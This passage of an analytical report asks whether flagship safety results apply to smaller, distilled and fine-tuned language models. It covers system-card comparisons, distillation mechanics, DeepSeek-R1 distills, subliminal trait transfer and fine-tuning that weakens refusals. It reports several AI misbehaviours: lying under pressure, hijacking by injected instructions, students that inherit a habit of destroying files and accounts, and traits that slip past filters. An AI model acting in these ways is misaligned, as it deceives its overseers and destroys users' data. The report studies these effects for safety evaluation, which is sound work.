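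It is also a claim about behaviour, so it requires evidence that the two models behave alike. The audit provides some evidence, because it found no large differences between them, but the models' awareness of testing puts its results in doubt. Examining Haiku's internal workings would have provided more independent evidence, but Anthropic reserved that work for its most capable models.

### Why Haiku 4.5 got a lower safety level

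Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic assigns each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), which determines the safety and security measures the company must apply. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 were at ASL-3, so showing that Haiku 4.5 was weaker than either would not have justified putting it at ASL-2. Anthropic tested Haiku 4.5 directly and compared it with Claude Sonnet 4, which it had released at ASL-2 in May 2025.

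| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory protocols | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| DNA and protein sequences | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloning scenarios | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Reading scientific figures | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Virology questions | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Evading DNA-synthesis screening, third criterion | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Hard software problems solved | 36.6% | 36.7% |
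| Hacking challenges solved | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

To elicit Haiku 4.5's capabilities, Anthropic tested several versions of the model, including "helpful-only" ones, and reported results from the version that scored highest on most tests. It also ran its tests for ASL-4, the next level, and Haiku scored clearly below Sonnet 4 on all of them.

Readers can check the conclusion about autonomy against a published threshold. A model reaches the ASL-3 checkpoint if it solves half of the hard software problems, and Haiku 4.5 solved just over a third. For biology, Anthropic doesn't give the thresholds in Haiku's card and refers readers to the card for Sonnet 4.5. Its case for Haiku rests mainly on a comparison with Sonnet 4. Haiku beat Sonnet 4 on three of the eight biology scores in the table, so the argument isn't simply that Haiku is the weaker model.

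The two long virology tasks are the hardest to interpret. Each has a part on designing genetic sequences and a part on designing protocols. On sequence design, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.87 in the first task and 0.19 in the second. Anthropic concluded that the model wasn't reliably good at it. That is reasonable, but a difference this large could also mean that the second test understated Haiku's ability. Expert red-teaming might have shown which explanation was right, but Anthropic left it out.

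In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It strengthened protection against theft of the model's weights and added classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ASL-2 doesn't require these extra measures, so more depends on whether the model itself refuses.

Haiku 4.5 was slightly less strict in this area than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5. When asked how to synthesise the smallpox virus, Haiku 3.5 refused outright, while Haiku 4.5 gave extensive warnings and then a theoretical outline. Anthropic judged the outline not nearly detailed enough to cause harm, and said it was working on making refusals more consistent.

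### Haiku 5.5, a year later

Anthropic released a new small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, on 7 October 2026. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026), Anthropic says the model costs about 75% less to run on average than Haiku 4.5 and recommends it as a subagent that does coding work for larger Claude models. Anthropic again tested the small model directly. Pogorelec (2026) reports the main safety results in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*.

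Haiku 5.5 is much closer to the larger Claude models in office work than in hacking. On GDPval-AA, which tests office work, it scored 1,620 to Sonnet 5.5's 1,840. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Sonnet would win about 78% of comparisons. In a test of multi-stage cyber operations, a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 completed only 3.3% of challenges, while Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1% and Opus 5.5 completed 67.6%. An estimate of Haiku's hacking ability based on its office work would have been far too high.

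However, Haiku 5.5 beat Sonnet 5, a larger and slightly older model whose system card dates from June 2026, on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws. Anyone arguing that Haiku 5.5 is weaker than the "larger Claude models" would therefore need to specify which models and which test.

Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 stricter cybersecurity safeguards than Haiku 4.5 but lighter ones than its other recent models. These safeguards allow more defensive work than Sonnet 5.5's but still block penetration testing. Haiku 5.5's low score on multi-stage operations is good evidence that lighter safeguards are appropriate, and Anthropic has that score because it tested the model separately.

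Pogorelec reports that Haiku 5.5 refused about 82.6% of malicious computer-use requests, up from 58.9% for Haiku 4.5 and more than either Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5. It resisted prompt injection about as well as the bigger models in tests with adaptive attackers, but did worse than both on a separate Gray Swan benchmark. In Anthropic's tests without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model before a conversation), it also handled long conversations about weapons less well than Haiku 4.5 did.

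Larger Claude models have also improved in some respects and worsened in others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests in agent tests less often than the other models compared, but was the most willing to help with permitted security work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates that model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models.

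### Grok 4 Fast beside Grok 4

xAI's two cards are both short, and their dates are a month apart. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company repeats every test for which it gave scores in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). It also reports behaviour with reasoning switched off, an option that customers can choose for speed. The Grok 4 figures below are for the version that xAI sells to developers. Lower is better in the first seven rows, and higher means more capable in the rest.

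| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4 Fast | Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests answered after a system-message jailbreak | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Malicious agent tasks carried out | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Successful hijacking by injected instructions | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Lying under pressure | 43% | 47% | 63% |
| Political bias, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
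| Sycophancy | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Finding errors in biology protocols | 47% | 39% | – |
| Virology troubleshooting | 60% | 54.5% | – |
| Chemistry knowledge | 83% | 77.5% | – |
| Cybersecurity knowledge | 79% | 81.4% | – |
| Hacking challenges solved | 43% | 30% | – |

With reasoning on, Grok 4 Fast did as well as Grok 4 or better at refusing harmful requests and resisting attacks. It did worse on honesty, political bias and sycophancy. The difference in honesty could be chance on a test of 1,000 questions, but turning reasoning off raised the rate of lying by 16 percentage points, which is too large to be chance. The political-bias score more than doubled, and xAI doesn't comment on the change.

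xAI concluded that Grok 4 Fast "approaches but remains below" Grok 4's dangerous capabilities. This is right for most of the tests, though not for cybersecurity knowledge, where Grok 4 Fast scored slightly higher. Being weaker than Grok 4 also doesn't make the model weak. Human experts score 38.4% on the biology protocols and 22.1% on virology troubleshooting, so Grok 4 Fast beat them on both, by a wide margin in virology. xAI kept its filters for biological and chemical weapons in place for the smaller model.

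xAI still relied on its Grok 4 assessments for autonomous hacking, radiological and nuclear risks. Outside testers had found that Grok 4 was below the level of a human professional at hacking, and Grok 4 Fast solved fewer hacking challenges than Grok 4, which supports applying that finding to the smaller model. xAI hadn't tested either model's radiological or nuclear abilities. Its Grok 4 assessment of those risks relied on the reasoning that governments restrict the necessary information and materials.

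### Where small models do better and worse

When tested separately, small models usually refuse harmful requests about as well as their larger counterparts, and sometimes better. They more often do worse on tasks that require truthfulness, even-handedness or care in following instructions. OpenAI's o4-mini likewise refused about as well as o3 but made up more answers and followed rules less reliably.

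One likely reason is that developers train models directly to refuse, and a small model can learn to recognise an obviously harmful request. Following a subtle instruction or noticing that a user's suggestion is wrong takes more general ability. Refusal scores are also so close to 100% that they leave little room for differences between models.

Small models usually score lower on dangerous capabilities than the flagship of their own generation, but gpt-5-thinking-mini's results in simulated network attacks are an exception. How they compare with an older flagship is less predictable. For example, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.7 Flash reached a warning level for weapons-related risks that Gemini 3.1 Pro had not.

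### Comparing tests from different dates

Developers change their tests, and this can affect results far more than the difference between two models does. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that Haiku 4.5 wrongly refused 0.02% of harmless requests. A year later, when Anthropic compared it with Haiku 5.5, its rate was 3.05%, about 150 times as high. Anthropic may have chosen harder questions, and it tested the newer model with instructions from its consumer app. Haiku 5.5 wrongly refused 0.82% of requests, nearly three quarters less than Haiku 4.5 in the same 2026 comparison. Comparing Haiku 5.5's rate with the 2025 figure would instead suggest a 41-fold increase.

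xAI's political-bias scores could have a similar problem. xAI describes the Grok 4 test as pairs of questions with the two sides swapped, and describes the Grok 4 Fast test more loosely, as paired questions on political topics. The Fast card has no column for Grok 4, so it isn't clear whether xAI used the same questions for both.

xAI also credits Grok 4's system prompt with making the model lie less. Grok 4 Fast's prompt contained no explicit instruction against deception. When xAI added one, the rate of lying with reasoning on fell from 47% to 21%, less than half of Grok 4's 43%. Which model lies less therefore depends on whether their prompts match. The Fast card is inconsistent about the original prompt, since another passage describes an instruction to be honest as already in place.

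The gap between a small model and its flagship can depend on which version of the flagship is used for comparison. Grok 4 Fast scored 54.5% on virology troubleshooting, slightly below Grok 4's 60% in the developer version and far below its 71% in the consumer app.

Anthropic avoided the problem in its test of malicious coding requests. It rewrote the test between the releases of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, then published new scores for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 3.5 alongside those for Haiku 4.5.

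## Whether safety behaviour survives distillation

A developer that distils a flagship but doesn't test the smaller model has to assume that the flagship's safety training carried over. Anthropic and xAI didn't need this assumption because they tested their small models directly. Distillation is good at passing on skills, such as mathematics and coding, from teacher to student, but it passes on safety behaviour much less predictably, and the outcome depends on choices that the teacher's test results don't reflect.

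### How distillation works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the classic method, described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the student learns to match these probabilities. The developer does the following:

1. Choose a set of prompts.
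2. Run the teacher on them and record its probabilities.
3. Run the student on the same text and record its probabilities.
4. Adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, and repeat.

If the teacher gives token i a score of zᵢ, its probability is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / t)

Here t is the temperature. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so the student learns more about the teacher's second and third choices. The student's probabilities, qᵢ, use the same formula and temperature, and training reduces this loss:

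loss = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

Suppose a user asks for something harmful and the teacher gives three possible first words, "Sorry", "I" and "Sure", scores of 4, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. At a temperature of 2, they are 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 1, a student that matches the teacher exactly has a loss of about 0.44. A student that swaps the probabilities of "Sorry" and "Sure" has a loss of about 3.84, so training pushes that student strongly towards refusing.

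Developers often add a second loss, L_hard, that trains the model to predict the correct answer. *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024) gives the total as L = L_hard + αL_soft, where L_soft is the loss above and α sets its weight.

A simpler form of distillation needs only the teacher's text. The teacher answers the prompts, and the developer fine-tunes the student to predict each token of those answers. The loss for each token is −log q, where q is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. This is the first loss with all of the teacher's probability placed on that token, so the student no longer learns how likely the teacher was to write other tokens.

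In a third form, on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them.

### What decides whether refusals carry over

In all three forms, the loss is computed only on the prompts the developer chose. If none of those prompts is harmful, the loss does not directly reward the student for refusing.

A developer can deliberately pass on refusals by including harmful prompts among the distillation prompts. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) describes a way to repair a model that has lost its refusals. The student learns to match the original, safe version of the model on harmful prompts and the damaged version on ordinary tasks, so that it keeps the damaged version's specialist skill.

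A student can also learn a teacher's caution without its unnecessary refusals. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but students trained from it learned its safety behaviour and did not over-refuse. The result held for four different underlying models. This is encouraging for distillation, but it also means that the teacher's rate of unnecessary refusals was useless for estimating the students' rate.

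Filtering can remove refusals from the training data. A developer who keeps only correct answers to mathematics questions will throw out every answer in which the teacher declined to help.

If a student model already refuses harmful requests, distillation can weaken that behaviour even when all the new data is harmless. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) traces most of this loss to the chat template, the formatting that marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant. Using the template for the student during training consistently reduced safety, while using it only for the teacher did little harm. Two developers could therefore distil the same teacher on the same prompts and get students that refuse at different rates.

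Choosing a larger teacher doesn't ensure that safety behaviour survives distillation. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), students trained on teachers' written reasoning about safety ended up with different levels of safety depending on the teacher, but the safety gap between teacher and student did not correlate with the teacher's size or capability. A 14-billion-parameter student also lost 48–57% of its general usefulness when it learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

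### The distilled DeepSeek-R1 models

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Its release paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, also announced six distilled models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 samples.

The students had little opportunity to learn R1's refusals. According to the supplement to DeepSeek's later Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), about 600,000 of the samples were reasoning problems, and DeepSeek kept only correct answers. It generated them with an early version of R1 from the first stage of reinforcement learning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that R1's safety training came in a second stage, which used a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts labelled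 safe or unsafe. Most of the students' data therefore came from a teacher that had not yet had safety training.

The other 200,000 samples covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation. DeepSeek reused some of them from an older model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's description of the samples doesn't mention refusals, though the older data may have included some. DeepSeek didn't use reinforcement learning on the student models, since its aim was to demonstrate distillation.

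Distillation transferred the skills well. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% and R1 scored 79.8%. Even the smallest student scored 28.9%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

DeepSeek tested R1 for safety but not the models distilled from it. The Nature supplement reports R1's results on six public safety benchmarks, 1,120 of the company's own questions, translations into 50 languages, and jailbreaks built from 2,232 templates. For the distilled models, it reports results on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. The January paper's headline results for those models were also on capability.

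R1's safety results on DeepSeek's own service would be a poor guide to the distilled models even if R1's behaviour had transferred perfectly, because the service checks conversations for risky keywords and has DeepSeek-V3 review the ones it flags. With this system, R1 gave unsafe answers to 8.5% of the company's test questions, or 4.3% when the questions included jailbreaks. Without it, the figures were 25.2% and 85.9%. Someone who downloads a distilled model doesn't get the review system, so the figures without it are the relevant ones. DeepSeek advises companies that deploy R1 to build a similar system.

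The most detailed outside test is in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025). It compared all six distilled models with the Instruct versions of the Qwen and Llama models, which Alibaba and Meta had trained to follow instructions. Judging by the percentages, it used 1,567 multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content and 463 questions that a model should decline. In each cell below, the Instruct model comes first and the distilled model second.

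| Model | Risky content recognised | Questions refused | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5% / 54.4% | 59.0% / 59.0% | 15.8% / 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0% / 66.5% | 64.1% / 60.5% | 7.1% / 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 69.2% / 76.5% | 60.7% / 59.4% | 3.7% / 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6% / 81.9% | 63.9% / 59.4% | 0% / 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7% / 82.1% | 63.7% / 62.9% | 0% / 0.9% |
| Llama 70B | 87.4% / 82.6% | 52.5% / 55.1% | 6.9% / 3.5% |

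Zhang and colleagues emphasise the harm done by distillation, and four of the six models got worse at recognising risky content. All six got worse at recognising discrimination, with the 7B model falling from 62% to 36%. But four of the six gave fewer harmful answers than the Instruct versions, and the other two gave six more and four more out of 463.

Also, the table is a before-and-after comparison only for Llama 70B. Zhang and colleagues treat the Instruct versions as the models that DeepSeek started from, but DeepSeek's own list shows that the other five started as base models. These lacked the Instruct versions' later training, so they had no refusals from that training to lose. For these five, the table compares two ways of turning a base model into an assistant.

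Llama 70B is therefore the best test of what distillation did to existing safety training, but the evidence on it conflicts. In the Chinese test, it recognised less of the risky content after distillation but refused slightly more often and gave half as many harmful answers. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found the distilled model less safe than the Llama 3.3 model it came from. The paper also found that the written reasoning of R1 models raised greater safety concerns than their final answers, so scoring only the answers could miss part of the problem. None of these comparisons shows how the students' refusals compare with R1's, because that requires scoring both on the same questions.

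Safety training after distillation helped. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and all six student models on about 50,000 samples that mixed safety instructions with reasoning problems. Refusals rose by about 18 percentage points and harmful answers fell by about 1.5, with no notable loss of reasoning ability.

Other developers have released distilled models with less safety-relevant training than their teachers. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B got its reasoning ability through distillation from Qwen3-235B-A22B, without the reinforcement learning stages used to train the larger model.

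### How traits pass through harmless data

The R1 models show how a student can miss out on a teacher's good behaviour. A student can also pick up bad behaviour from data that contains no trace of it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in July 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The experimenter tells a teacher model that it loves cats.
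2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The experimenter fine-tunes a student on the remaining lists, without mentioning cats.
5. Asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and a small Qwen model. It occurred when the teacher and student shared a base model, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). Later work traced much of the effect to divergence tokens, the few tokens that teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. Leaving these out of training mostly removed the effect.

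Weakened refusals can pass from teacher to student in much the same way as a fondness for cats. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed a teacher model's refusals to varying degrees by altering its internal activity. They then trained a copy of the original model on the teacher's answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts. The table shows how often each model gave unsafe answers to 100 harmful prompts.

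| Suppression of the teacher's refusals | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The first row is evidence that safety can survive distillation. The student of a safe teacher stayed almost as safe, even though the training data contained no harmful prompts. Unlike most of the R1 students, this student already refused some harmful requests before distillation.

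König and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the student's rise in unsafe answers by the teacher's. The student's rise is measured against a student of the unaltered teacher. At the strongest setting, transfer is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 61%, for Qwen2.5 and 32% for Llama-2, though 19% of the Llama-2 teacher's outputs were garbled at that setting. At a setting of 0.15, transfer is 35% for Qwen2.5 and only 7% for Llama-2. Reducing a teacher's score by a fixed percentage therefore can't give the student's score.

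### Transfer between model families

Two newer experiments suggest that subliminal learning doesn't always require a shared base model, and that ordinary, meaningful text can carry traits to a wider range of models than lists of numbers can. If a shared base model were always required, subliminal learning would matter mainly to developers distilling within their own model families.

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of the same Qwen model. One tended to accept a risk of harm to people to meet a business goal, and the other tended to avoid it. Both versions then answered science and mathematics questions, and Tang and Yen trained student models on only the correct answers. Granite, an IBM model, avoided harm in 51.5% of test scenarios when it learned from the cautious version and 28.1% when it learned from the other. For a student from an older Qwen generation, the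 figures were 58.7% and 31.0%.

The students became more careful after distillation from the cautious teacher, so distillation can pass on good tendencies too. They also became less willing to take the practical option in scenarios where nobody was at risk. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and Granite hardly changed.

Excluding divergence tokens, which make up about 2% of the text, closed 59% of the gap for Granite and 29% for the older Qwen model. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect. The gap also appeared with on-policy distillation, where the student models learned from the teacher's scores without seeing its text.

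In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) to delete files and accounts when it could have archived or suspended them. The teacher then completed 400 safe tasks, such as listing directories, and the researchers discarded every record that mentioned deletion. Student models trained on the remaining records chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of 1,500 trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

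Some of that increase came from the training format rather than the teacher's habit, because a student whose teacher lacked the habit also became more destructive. This side effect disappeared when agents could look up information before acting, but the student whose teacher had the habit still irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of runs, against 6.4% for the original model. Students also became more destructive on average when a Llama model taught a Qwen model, and when both were Llama models of different sizes. Results varied widely between training runs, however, and the three students' rates in the main experiment ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%.

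### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues doubt that traits spread reliably through subliminal learning. Most subliminal learning experiments use LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their tests with number lists, the effect depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 13% with no system prompt. Llama 3.1 showed no effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes the effect as apparently brittle, but finds that related traits tend to transfer together.

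By contrast, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) produced subliminal learning in seven new tasks. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a preference for a particular word could pass to a student model that matched its teacher model's probabilities on meaningless prompts.

The objection from Nief and colleagues is strongest against the original experiments, because a company distilling a large model may well train all the weights, and number lists would then probably pass on little of the teacher's behaviour. The objection is weaker against the results with real answers and agent records, which give the student much more to learn from. But both Dang and colleagues and König and colleagues used LoRA, so their percentages are a poor guide to commercial products. The experimenters also deliberately built the bad traits into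 the teachers, and a flagship's accidental flaws might be weaker or harder to pass on.

### What filters and teacher tests miss

Filtering is still worthwhile because a student will readily learn from harmful text left in the data, but filtering can't establish that the remaining data is safe. Dang and colleagues found that neither a keyword filter nor a language model checking each record prevented transfer.

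The filter can itself create a pattern. In one training run, Dang and colleagues' filter removed 336 of the 400 records. The remaining 64 each looked harmless, but together they were an unusual selection, which a checker reading one record at a time would not notice.

Tests of the teacher help only if they cover the trait that transfers. Tang and Yen's two teachers complied with 5.5% and 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test, but in the business scenarios one avoided harm 25% of the time and the other 56%. A developer who ran only HarmBench would have missed this difference.

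Tang and Yen found no consistent difference in their student models' refusals either. But the teacher models barely differed in how often they refused, so this isn't evidence that refusals fail to transfer.

Tang and Yen trained their student models further after distillation. Preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, made the students more careful, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than students of the unmodified teacher given the same training. Fine-tuning on examples of safe answers made the students less careful in the business scenarios.

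The most direct remedy is to test the student, including in areas where the teacher did well. Researchers are also developing ways to find traits that nobody thought to test for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* compares how a student's weights change when it is trained on different datasets generated by the same teacher. Each dataset teaches different skills and so changes the weights differently, but a hidden trait shifts them in much the same direction. The method looks for that shared direction and can block it without anyone having to identify the trait.

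### Distillation by outside companies

A developer distilling its own flagship can record the teacher's full probabilities, add harmful prompts, continue with safety training, and publish the student's test results in the flagship's card or a separate one. If it skips those tests, readers at least know which company to ask about them.

An outside company usually has less to work with than the developer, since a paid service may show it only the flagship's text, after the developer's filters have removed some of it. The company chooses the prompts and the student model, and can delete every refusal before training. The developer may not know that the student exists, so nothing in the flagship's card applies to it, whether or not the terms of service allow distillation.

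DeepSeek made the six distilled R1 models by retraining models from Alibaba and Meta, with R1 as the teacher. Any safety tests that Alibaba and Meta ran covered their models before this retraining, and DeepSeek's own tests covered R1. The six distilled models, which are widely available, therefore had no safety results from DeepSeek.

Companies can also distil another developer's model by accident. DeepSeek trained the base model behind R1 on ordinary web pages and e-books, but acknowledges that some pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The company says the base model may have acquired knowledge from these answers indirectly, but that it did not deliberately add OpenAI's text in the final phase of the base model's training. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company also says R1's success did not depend on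 training on rivals' outputs.

That statement is about capability, and OpenAI's system cards can't show whether the OpenAI text also affected how R1 behaves. An outside company can't inspect how a closed flagship was trained either, so its best evidence about a student model's safety comes from testing that model.

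## How fine-tuning changes a model's measured safety

A customer's fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of a model that has had safety training, so the original's safety results seem more likely to apply to it than to a distilled model. But fine-tuning alters the weights that hold the effects of that training. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, sometimes drastically. In other cases, refusals stay as strong or get stronger.

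### The first experiments, in 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on public datasets. Two of these, Alpaca and Dolly, consist of everyday requests with helpful answers. A third, LLaVA-Instruct, is used to train models to discuss images. The researchers then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got the worst grade.

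| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning weakened refusals most for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, so a test that covered only other subjects would have understated the damage. Higher learning rates, which change the weights more at each step, generally made the damage worse.

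Qi and colleagues also found that deliberate attempts to remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning could do so far more thoroughly than fine-tuning on harmless data. The harmless cases matter more for inherited results, because a customer with ordinary data has no reason to suspect that the model's safety has changed.

### Harmless fine-tuning in newer models

Guo, Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026). They gave some copies extra safety training, then fine-tuned every copy on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, either adjusting all the weights or training only a LoRA add-on. The table shows how often each model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests.

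| Model | Extra safety examples | Before | All weights, 100 | All weights, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
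| Qwen2.5 7B | About 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Extra safety training lowered the starting rate to zero. After fine-tuning, however, the copies trained on 256 extra safety examples were less safe than the ordinary ones in seven of eight comparisons, so ranking the two by their scores before fine-tuning would usually have given the wrong order.

The "all weights" columns probably overstate what a careful customer would see. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the ordinary Llama model's score on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, fell from 69% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Few customers would keep such a model. The LoRA version still scored 65% and remained useful, so its 44.8% rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests is the most realistic warning in the table.

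Safety did hold in some cases. With LoRA and 100 examples, both ordinary models gave slightly fewer unsafe answers than before.

Researchers chose the data in these experiments, whereas Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had published online. They compared Llama 3.2 1B Instruct with eight related models, which scored an average of 4.9 points lower on the paper's safety scale. One of the eight is the version from before Meta's instruction training, so it isn't a fine-tune of the original, and it scored 17.5 points lower. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points and the median is 2. One fine-tuned model was 6.2 points safer than the original, and in a second group, based on Qwen3 1.7B, average safety didn't fall.

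These losses are small, possibly because the scale is not very sensitive. A version of the Llama model lost only 1.9 points even though its maker had deliberately removed its refusals.

### How much safety scores vary by chance

A difference of 2 or 3 points means little if repeating the experiment can move a score by more than that. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this variation directly in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*.

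The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B with LoRA on either Alpaca or Dolly, using 14,624 examples from each. Each run made five passes through the data, and they saved a copy of the model after every pass. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. With some further runs on the Llama model, this produced 150 tuned models. They tested these models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, and had another model judge whether each answer complied.

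Fine-tuning weakened refusals in every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the effect depended partly on the random seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs complied with 73% of the 440 requests under one seed and 82% under another, a difference of about 40 requests with nothing else changed.

Scores also varied when the researchers tested the same model five times at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. They generally varied more after fine-tuning. When asked to insult Asian students, one fine-tuned model in one test criticised the user for asking and in another wrote xenophobic abuse.

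Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the tuned Llama models less safe on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. Even for Llama, the ranges overlapped so much that a test with only one seed might have shown the opposite.

Responses that a benchmark scores the same can also differ in how harmful they are. When asked for insults to use against a relative at dinner, a fine-tuned Llama model made a harmless remark about the economy, while a fine-tuned Mistral model produced a list of insults. SORRY-Bench counted both as compliance, but a separate toxicity scorer gave the remark 0.04 out of 1 and the list 0.90.

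Fraser and colleagues describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, but they link to the base versions, which would have had little safety training to lose. If they used the base versions, the study is weaker evidence that fine-tuning removes safety training, though the variation between tuned models would still be real.

GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, complied with fewer unsafe requests after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, though its scores varied widely. Fraser and colleagues think OpenAI had added protections, whose effects outsiders can't separate from those of the training itself. But after training on Dolly, the model produced a death threat, and the researchers saw nothing like that from the original.

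### What one test run can certify

A single run is weak grounds for certifying a tuned model unless it passes by a wide margin. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to a particular request one time in ten. A tester who tries the request once will miss the problem 90% of the time, and one who tries it five times will miss it 59% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing the harmful answer takes 29 attempts. If the answer comes up one time in a hundred, it takes 299.

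Models without fine-tuning have the same problem. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testing each prompt once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. It also reports that answers flipped between refusal and compliance more often at higher temperatures, averaging 7.8% at a temperature of 0 and 19.4% at 1. A company that tests a model at 0 and sells it at 1 is therefore testing it at the most favourable temperature.

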